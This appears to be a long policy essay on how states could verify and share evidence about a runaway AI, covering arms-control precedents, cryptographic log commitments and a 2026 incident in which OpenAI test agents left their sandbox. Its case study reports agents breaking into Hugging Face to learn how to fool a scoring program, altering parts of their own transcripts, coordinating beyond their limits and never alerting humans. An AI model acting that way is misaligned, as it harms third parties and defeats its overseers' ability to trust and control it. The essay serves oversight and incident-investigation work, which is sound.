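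Two further assumptions in the models are doubtful. The first is that Beijing can take the evidence it is shown at face value, but transcripts can be altered or staged. The second is that the sender always wants the receiver to rate what it has more highly. Washington wants Beijing to believe that the AI is dangerous, but may not want it to know how capable the AI is. For all these reasons, Beijing should lower its confidence only modestly when Washington withholds a transcript. It should be more suspicious if Washington refuses to share something that would give little away, such as a hash.

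### When openness makes a state less safe

Even a government willing to give up commercial secrets might fear that its evidence would help a rival attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms agreements. States could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each needs to check that the other is complying. The checks have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they leave the inspected state open to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, there is no deal, even though both would prefer one.

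Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. The trade-off doesn't always prevent a deal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles, which each could count by satellite without entering the other's bases.

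A warning about one incident requires less openness than an arms treaty, because the recipient needs to know about only one system for a short time. But sharing AI evidence can be more dangerous than letting an inspector see a missile, because a rival that obtains a weights file has a copy of the model.

Proof of a very powerful system could also invite sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. A rival that believed in this strategy could conclude from an American transcript that it was time to sabotage the American project. The transcript might also help it choose a target if it showed where the developer's most important computers were.

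Concealment could invite sabotage too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress and may mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough. A government that fears its rival is close to one, and expects the rival to attack first, may act without waiting for better information. The essay adds that spying to monitor progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal secrets, so a state that hides everything may also provoke more espionage.

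It's unclear which danger is greater in general, but a loss-of-control report is unusual because it reveals both that the AI is powerful and that its owner can't direct it. The rival therefore has less reason to fear that the owner will soon use the AI to dominate it, and more reason to fear an accident. Washington would be asking for help in disabling the escaped copies anyway, so its concern would be to stop Beijing from extending the effort to American data centres. For that purpose, the location and behaviour of the copies would be safer to share than details of the model's full abilities.

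### Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma

Governments have faced a similar choice for decades when they discover that another state is breaking international rules. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call it a "disclosure dilemma". They define sensitive information as private information whose wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever released it. They call this harm the "adaptation cost". The "incrimination benefit" is what a state gains by proving a rival's guilt or its own innocence. A state faces the dilemma only when disclosure would bring both the cost and the benefit.

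During the wars in Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs. Serbian leaders learned from them what the drones could see, which allowed them to go back and destroy mass graves. The United States won much support by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but an internal study found that the disclosures had impaired its intelligence collection. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not disclose them.

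Intelligence agencies can "scrub" a finding by removing the sensitive details before sharing it. Companies do much the same when they redact a report, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Carnegie and Carson point out that the missing details are often what the recipient needs to check the claim or investigate further, and that they might also overcome the recipient's suspicion of a party with a stake in the outcome. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its companies' costs, so the EU couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. Beijing would have the same difficulty with a redacted transcript.

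Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state gives it the sensitive details, its experts compare them with other information, and it publishes only its conclusions. Laboratories that test disputed chemical samples play a similar role. The organisation needs secure storage, strict rules about who may see what, and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement.

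The best evidence that this works comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence states had given the agency and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They concluded that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

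It is hard to be sure that better protection was the cause. The end of the Cold War made the reforms possible, but it changed much else in nuclear politics. The agency also wanted outside information more after 1991, when it learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. Carnegie and Carson try to control for other influences, but much of this intelligence sharing is secret, so any count is probably incomplete.

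Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge drawbacks. States choose what to share, so a state with good intelligence can direct attention towards its enemies and away from its friends. An organisation that relies on secret evidence is less open, and states that never see the evidence have to trust its judgement. Leaks are a constant risk, although Carnegie and Carson found them rare in the organisations they studied. One official told them that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. These systems were still useful because they kept most other states out. That would do little to protect AI secrets, because the rival that the reporting party most wants to keep out is likely to be one of those few governments.

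The theory fits a victim's accusation better than a confession. According to Carnegie and Carson, states normally withhold evidence against themselves, and a secure organisation doesn't change that. A government reporting its own runaway AI would be confessing to a failure, so it would need some other reason to share evidence, such as getting help or clearing itself of suspicion of a deliberate attack. Even the hope of clearing its name may not be enough. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry in 1998, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped its defence.

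### What happened when states shared intelligence with the IAEA

Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton considers information sharing between them critical to verifying arms control, but warns that it creates risks for both and remains controversial.

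A case from late 2012 shows how leaks can harm inspectors. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a document, said to be Iranian, with calculations about a nuclear weapon's yield. They wanted to strengthen their case, and the Associated Press published the document. Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Intel Inside* that the IAEA had probably already seen it and debated whether it was genuine. The agency's director general would neither confirm nor deny this.

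Hibbs warned that the agency would lose credibility if it didn't vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully. Russia was already complaining that the agency's inspections were "intelligence-driven", and feared that bad information would give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies. After the leak, Iran's ambassador said that Western states wanted to enter "the national security domain of member states". Beijing could say much the same about an American request to search Chinese servers.

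Even when states shared evidence, they continued to withhold detail. According to Hibbs, a government might degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which made them harder to authenticate. The agency sometimes rejected what it received. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. An examiner that has publicly contradicted the United States would be more persuasive to China.

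When governments gave the IAEA intelligence about another state, the accused state had no assured chance to answer. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes an assessment that governments passed intelligence to a senior official or gave a closed briefing at their own mission, and that there was no established process for showing it to the accused state. The IAEA could work this way because the accused state didn't have to agree with its conclusion before others acted. In the invented case, the servers are in China, so anyone who examined the American evidence would have to convince the Chinese government, from which Washington was hiding it.

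## The Hugging Face incident as a test of evidence sharing

The closest real case to the invented one is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was an easier case than a warning between rivals, because both companies operate in the United States and were willing to share information, and Hugging Face had shut the intruder out before it announced anything. Even so, nobody worked out whose AI was responsible until a week after the attack ended.

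The case tests only part of a loss-of-control claim. The agents acted outside OpenAI's authority for more than a week before the company understood what was happening. It was then able to stop them, so it never had to prove that it couldn't switch off its own system.

### What each company knew, and when

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
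| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Suffers the break-in and ends it on the 13th | Has records of the attack but doesn't know about it |
| 16 July | Announces that an AI agent broke in, model unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Gets another alert and sees no connection to Hugging Face |
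| 20 July | Compares findings with OpenAI | Realises that its own agents were probably the intruders |
| 21 July | | Admits this publicly |

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the break-in from start to finish. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost track of its own test. A rival government would probably be even slower to think of that, since it has more reason to expect an attack.

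Hugging Face used AI to read the logs. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September. They ran it on their own computers, so no attack data or passwords left the company. A Chinese victim could investigate an attack by an American AI in the same way, without sending its logs to an American company.

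A more detailed technical timeline followed in late July. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprinted its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While ending the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer the agents had been working from, and matched them to Hugging Face's logs. A victim can't count on finding such a computer, and in a dispute between states it might be in a third country, whose government would have to agree to the search.

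These records could support the first two parts of the claim, that harm occurred and that an AI caused it, but they did not establish whose AI it was or whether anyone had sent it.

OpenAI had the transcripts, the test settings and the staff who ran the test, yet it understood the attack later than Hugging Face, the victim, did. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. When the alert came on 19 July, OpenAI's staff saw unusual activity inside its own network but did not connect it with Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in two days earlier.

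The link emerged on 20 July from a few small details. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. The company had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

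These matches connected the two investigations and revealed almost nothing about the model. Each company told the other what it had found. Rivals might refuse to do that, but cryptographic methods can compare two lists without disclosing the entries that don't match.

OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day and wrote that the models had broken in to get the answers to their test. A week later it added seven bullet points, including a disclosure that the more capable model was a research prototype never meant for release. In early August, its staff told a security conference that the agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May. OpenAI published the full technical report three weeks later.

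The public account grew and changed for five weeks. These changes are weak evidence either way, because an honest company learns more as it investigates, and a government with a cover story would also revise its story as new facts came out.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine its evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

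The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and full chain of thought, and a copy of an improvised message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the internal model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had taken it out of use. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

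OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

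The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had handled its own investigation, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether similar incidents had happened before. It also left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network.

The first set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI supplied was far from complete. To check it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of them to an agent. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the first set contained around 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, which it had chosen with a simple search that the investigators could check. In a new sample of 100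 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

A rival's experts would want a test like this because it can expose a developer that shares only convenient records. The test still requires some trust in OpenAI, which supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Beijing would probably object to a defence of OpenAI that relied on an OpenAI model's summaries. Hugging Face's analysis avoided this problem because it used another company's model.

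### What they found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. Many agents wrote in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but very few refrained. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. They also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

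The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Both companies had thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face could see what the agents had taken, but it had to guess why. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers, but wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

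A rival would care most about whether a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The investigators' findings fit this, since the assignments they traced on the message board came from other agents. But their seven questions did not include whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the attack to happen, and they relied mainly on records of the agents, not of the staff.

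### How OpenAI protected its secrets

The investigators saw far more than they could publish. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information not already public. When it removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to let readers know that information was missing.

OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chain of thought, although the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. They used angle brackets for parts whose meaning they were unsure of.

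OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for the limit. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even 100 short excerpts would be far less data than the 1,000 full examples used to train s1, the open model that learned from a Google model's reasoning. OpenAI may also have worried about what particular excerpts revealed. It was less restrictive in its own summary of the incident, published the same day, which quotes more than a dozen lines of chain of thought that OpenAI chose itself.

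OpenAI also withheld some figures about the transcripts, part of the investigators' method for estimating missing data, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. It even withheld part of the nickname of one of the main coordinating agents, which appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]", with the bracketed word replacing the withheld text.

The exercise took four weeks from agreement to publication. The investigators submitted their first full draft on 1 August, then went through several rounds of feedback and redaction that ended on 24 August. The delay was tolerable because the attack was over, but in the invented case the copies would have been spreading the whole time.

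### What the redaction summary statement assures

The investigators put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of their report. They wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it, they would have had to change the statement, and readers would have known that something was wrong without learning the secret.

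The value of the investigators' statement depends on what they had seen. If a transcript had contained an order from an OpenAI employee to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI could have deleted the order from the report, but the investigators could not honestly have made the same statement, because the order would have answered their question about the agents' instructions. If the employee had instead given the order in a private message that the investigators never received, OpenAI would have had nothing to redact, and the statement would have been the same.

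The statement covers only information that was important to the investigators' conclusions, which concern seven questions about a period of two and a half weeks. OpenAI could have removed important information about anything else, and the statement would still be true. The statement also excludes redactions that the report mentions, including the missing context about how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. A Chinese official who suspected that the model was a weapon would want that context.

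Readers also have to take the word of the three investigators. OpenAI's comments on the report covered more than secrets, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They also disclose in a footnote that they knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The disclosure should reassure readers who already trust them, but a hostile government could cite it as a reason to ignore the report.

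A stronger version for use between states could list the records the examiners never saw and the requests the developer refused. Wijk and colleagues provide some of this in the body of their report. For example, they disclose that they asked for broader data on 3 August and that OpenAI at first chose to proceed without supplying it.

### The critics, and METR's case for the arrangement

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026), which reported his criticism, also asked why OpenAI hadn't given the investigators access to the internal model and why it had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs.

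Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, which leaves just under 10% missing. They attributed the gaps partly to resets of the test computers, which erased recent records, and partly to transcripts that broke off early. Neither cause suggests that anyone at OpenAI destroyed evidence, but a suspicious government could explain the gaps differently.

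Other criticism concerned OpenAI's own 37-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it contained no code and left out the exact prompt that told the agents what to do. Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. The investigators described the prompt in general terms, but a rival would want to read it to see what OpenAI had authorised.

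Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, think developers should not have this much choice. They had already argued in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), that the incident showed a need for better rules on sharing information. California's new law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

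After the reports came out, Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States and for which aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An AI investigation would start only after a clear trigger and cover only that incident, and the law could protect some confidential information.

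Some officials used their existing powers. On 20 August, Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law, with 16 requests and a deadline of 14 September. One request was for the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal communications and technical information by 1 October, CyberScoop reported.

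METR had wanted more than it got. In July, according to The Decoder, it urged independent investigations after such incidents and wanted investigators to be able to search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Wijk and colleagues still call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and they want to reduce the reasons a company might have for keeping quiet. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when they found gaps.

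Speed supports METR's case, since the investigators began work eight days after OpenAI's admission, while Alabama took a month to send its subpoena. But a voluntary investigation can examine only what the developer agrees to show. The power to demand staff messages would be more useful than quick access to transcripts for testing whether anyone ordered an attack.

### If the victim had been in a rival state

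Schneier wrote that if the intruder had been a Chinese model from a Chinese company, the incident would have been an international crisis. Suppose instead that OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in China.

Beijing would have noticed that OpenAI did not admit its role until five days after the victim announced the break-in. A government disowning an operation would also have waited for the victim to find out. In hindsight, OpenAI's 17 July message asking whether its own data were safe could look like an attempt to learn how much the victim knew.

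The victim's own records would have contained some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, which a spy agency would rarely use just to obtain test materials, yet the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to their test. However, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories, which a spy might well have wanted.

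The two sides would have had no shared courts. Hugging Face could report the break-in to the police, and American officials could demand documents from OpenAI, but a Chinese prosecutor would have no practical way to make OpenAI hand anything over. The federal investigator that Arnold and Llerena propose would do little to reassure Beijing, because it would be part of the government Beijing suspected.

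Both sides would also have lacked investigators they could jointly trust. METR and Redwood are American organisations, and Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. Chinese officials would want their own experts on site, and the US government would be very unlikely to let them read 1,300 unredacted transcripts.

A Chinese victim would also have had more to lose by sharing information. Hugging Face took little risk when it told OpenAI which stolen credentials it had already replaced. A Chinese company that told an American company the same thing would be revealing to a suspected attacker which stolen credentials might still work.

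## Showing that records are genuine and complete

If Washington sent Beijing some of its records, Chinese experts would want to know whether they were genuine and whether the records they didn't receive would change the conclusion. A record is authentic if it comes from the stated source, unaltered if nobody has changed it since its creation, complete if it covers everything it is supposed to cover, and true if events happened as it describes. Any one of these four properties can hold while the other three fail.

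| Property | Example in which only this property holds |
|---|---|
| Authentic | The developer's own log, after an employee has deleted some entries and put false ones in their place |
| Unaltered | A short fake transcript that a third country wrote in the developer's name and nobody has touched since |
| Complete | A fake log in the developer's name that lists everything the agent did, but in which someone later changed all the times |
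| True | An outsider's accurate notes on part of the incident, which the outsider later reworded and passed off as the developer's log |

A digital signature helps show that a record is genuine. The developer signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a valid signature shows only that the signer had the secret key, which an agent loose in the developer's network might have stolen.

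### Committing to records without revealing them

A commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a log now and decide later which parts to show. It takes four steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each record as soon as the record exists.
2. Every few minutes, the software combines the new hashes into a single one, which the developer publishes or lodges with a third party. The records themselves stay secret.
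3. After an incident, the developer hands over the records it is willing to reveal.
4. The receiving party hashes those records itself and checks the result against the published value. If anyone has changed even one character, the two won't match.

The idea is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces it to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes in a chain to prove when a document existed.

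The usual way to combine the hashes is a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has four records, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together to get AB and the last two to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which is the only value the developer publishes. To prove later that C was in the log without revealing A, B or D, the developer hands over C, the hash of D and the value AB. The receiving party hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and checks that the result matches the published root.

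Proving that one record belongs to the committed set takes two extra hashes for a log of four records, and one more each time the log doubles in size. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions, so a proof for one of them would take about 15 hashes, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Much larger logs are also practical. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

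A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. If D must be either "approved" or "refused", Beijing could hash both words and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. (Cryptographic proofs can go further and establish facts about committed records without revealing any of them.)

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype for AI agents. It encrypts each record with its own key, so a developer can reveal three records out of a thousand by sharing only those three keys. Each published root also depends on the one before it, so deleting a whole batch of records is detectable. In tests on simulated agent activity, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and publishing the roots for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The prototype leaves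 out the chain of thought, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer worried about a dispute with a rival might prefer to commit to the chain of thought as well and keep it secret, because the developer can't add the commitment afterwards.

### What a commitment leaves open

A hash does not show when it was made. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in eight days after the attack ended. If a developer in that position first published a hash of its logs on the day of its admission, a rival would know only that nobody had changed the logs since. Timestamps in the records may not help much either. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

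The developer therefore has to store its hashes somewhere it doesn't control, before anyone knows there will be a dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A developer could use a timestamping service, which signs each hash together with the time, or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five options and found that only the blockchain suits parties that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust.

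Rival governments might be able to use a simpler method. The developer could send its hashes directly to the rival, which would learn little from them except how often they arrive. The rival would have little reason to doubt the dates, because its own files would show when each hash arrived.

A dishonest developer could also prepare two versions of a log, commit to both and later reveal whichever suits it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by counting only the first commitment that a named recorder makes for each period and treating a second, conflicting one as evidence of misbehaviour.

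A timestamp can prove that a log entry hasn't changed since it was stamped, but not that the entry was true in the first place. Software also can't hash a record that nobody wrote, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an "explicit non-goal" of their system. Zhao (2026) makes the same distinction in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Hash chains and signatures protect the entries in a log, but to check whether any are missing, an auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

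Missing records are most damaging to claims that something never happened. Zhao imagines a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to an outsider. One such email disproves the claim if a complete log of permissions shows no approval for it. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every email, such as the records of a mail gateway that all of them must pass through. If a necessary record is missing and nothing else disproves the claim, the verdict is "undecidable".

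"Nobody directed the AI" is the same kind of claim, and a gateway does not record spoken instructions. Zhao advises stating the policy, the period, the necessary records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence. A developer might then claim only that no employee's account sent the agents an instruction through the testing system between two dates. Beijing could check that claim, but would still not know whether anyone had given spoken orders.

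### Evidence that the suspect could reach

The AI under investigation may also have changed the evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed. So a developer and its examiners can hand over false records even if they are all honest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish between log entries made before and after an intruder takes over the computer that keeps the log. Anyone can detect changes to the earlier entries if their hashes were sent elsewhere before the takeover, but nothing guarantees that the later entries are true. Committing hashes more often shortens the gap between the last safe hash and the takeover but doesn't eliminate it. For a runaway AI, the early records are therefore the most trustworthy. The later ones, which might show what it did after escaping, need corroboration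 from a computer it never controlled.

For example, OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July the agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had edited or deleted enough messages to matter, but couldn't rule it out. Hourly hashes stored elsewhere would have let them check every message that existed before the agents gained that access.

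Random sampling is a partial remedy. If 7% of transcripts are altered and an examiner picks 30 at random, the chance that at least one of them is altered is about 89% (1 − 0.93^30). The examiner must still recognise the alteration. An examiner who recognises only half of the altered transcripts would catch at least one about 66% of the time.

Sampling works best after a commitment. If the developer commits to all 1,300 transcripts before the receiving party chooses 30, it can't replace any awkward ones. The developer also reveals only those 30, though even they could contain valuable secrets. Sampling is poor at finding anything rare. If one transcript out of 1,300 contained a human order to attack, a random sample of 30 would include it only about 2% of the time.

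### Chain of custody and outside records

A chain of custody is a list of who collected a piece of evidence, who has held it since and what each of them did with it. Courts use it to decide whether someone could have tampered with an exhibit. With digital evidence, the collector also records a hash, and each later holder can check that their copy still matches it. In the invented case, the list would name the engineer who copied the logs, the machine they came from and every official who handled them on the way to Beijing.

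The list starts only when someone collects the evidence. The message board had existed for 12 days before OpenAI copied it, so a rival could learn nothing about those days even from a perfect custody record starting on 20 July. The list can also reveal a secret. If an American intelligence agency intercepted the evidence, the first entry would identify the source Washington wants to protect.

Records that outsiders hold are valuable because the developer didn't write them. A cloud company knows when an account started a server and who paid for it. A network operator may know which addresses exchanged data and when, though usually not what the data contained. A victim may have the commands that reached its machines. A liar would have to alter several organisations' records consistently to make a false account fit them all. An agent that controls the victim's servers could alter some of these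 records itself, so logs that the victim stored elsewhere are better evidence.

A mismatch between records is useful too. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the RFC Editor's standard for these logs, lets anyone with a signed timestamp from a log demand proof that the log includes the matching entry. Failure to supply that proof is evidence that the log isn't operating correctly. Beijing could apply the same test to a developer. If a victim recorded a command from an agent that was still running on the developer's computers, the developer's committed log should contain that command. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or someone has falsified it.

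Outside records have to come from sources that neither the developer nor the reporting state controls. Beijing might regard an American cloud company's records as little better than Washington's own. Records from the German and Brazilian hosting companies in the invented case would be more convincing, and records from Chinese companies more convincing still. But none of these companies could have recorded an order given inside the developer's offices.

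### The Chinese ship and the false intelligence report

Evidence can also be false when nobody has lied. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

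*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people told CNN about an incident that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also used AI to write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work. American forces then prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence.

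The account rests on anonymous sources, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the report was authentic, and nothing suggests that anyone altered it after the analyst finished. A signature and a timestamp would only have made the mistaken report more persuasive. Officials found the error by going back to the raw intelligence, which a rival can't do if it receives only a summary.

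Chinese commentators took a similar view. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who stressed checking information against several sources. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries could cooperate on AI safety without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to warn Beijing without revealing them, but a scholar's remark doesn't commit the Chinese government to believing such a warning.

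One of the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse transcripts reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. A warning about a runaway AI could contain the same kind of error, because a large incident produces more records than people can read in time, so AI would have to help analyse them. Beijing would therefore have to allow for an honest mistake as well as a lie, and Washington should also allow for mistakes before it sends anything. Washington could link each statement in the warning to particular committed records and have a person read those records before sending it. Beijing's experts could then choose a few of the records and ask to see them.

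## Sharing attack indicators, as cyber defenders do

Genuine, complete records would still give away secrets if Washington sent them in full. Network defenders routinely avoid this problem by telling others what an attack looks like and leaving out most of how they found it. For example, a bank that discovers malicious software can share the software's hash without revealing which machine it was on or what else its staff saw. Security staff call this kind of information cyber threat intelligence.

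### Indicators, behaviour and attribution

Threat intelligence has three layers. Indicators are traces that others can search for, such as network addresses and file hashes. Descriptions of behaviour explain how the attacker works, and attribution names who is responsible.

| Layer | Example for an escaped AI | Use to the recipient | Shelf life | Risk to the sender's sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
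| Indicators | The address of a server running a copy | Software can search for it and block it at once | Often days, sometimes years | Low, unless only a secret source could have seen it |
| Behaviour | The agent rents servers through stolen accounts and leaves notes for other copies | Helps analysts find copies that have changed address | Usually longer, because habits are harder to change | Moderate, because it shows how closely the sender watched |
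| Attribution | The agent came from a named company and nobody directed it | Helps a government decide whom to blame and how to respond | Lasting, if correct | High, because the proof may be intercepted messages or full transcripts |

How long an indicator stays useful depends partly on how hard it is for the attacker to change. RFC Editor's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), an internet standards document, ranks file hashes among the easiest to change. Network addresses are often harder, since the attacker may need a new hosting provider and new code, and domain names are slightly harder still. Useful life also varies by attacker. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) studied three state-linked groups and found that the domains of one, the Chinese group APT10, lasted 591 days on average.

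Analysts usually describe attackers' behaviour using ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A defender can name a technique without quoting the log in which they found it.

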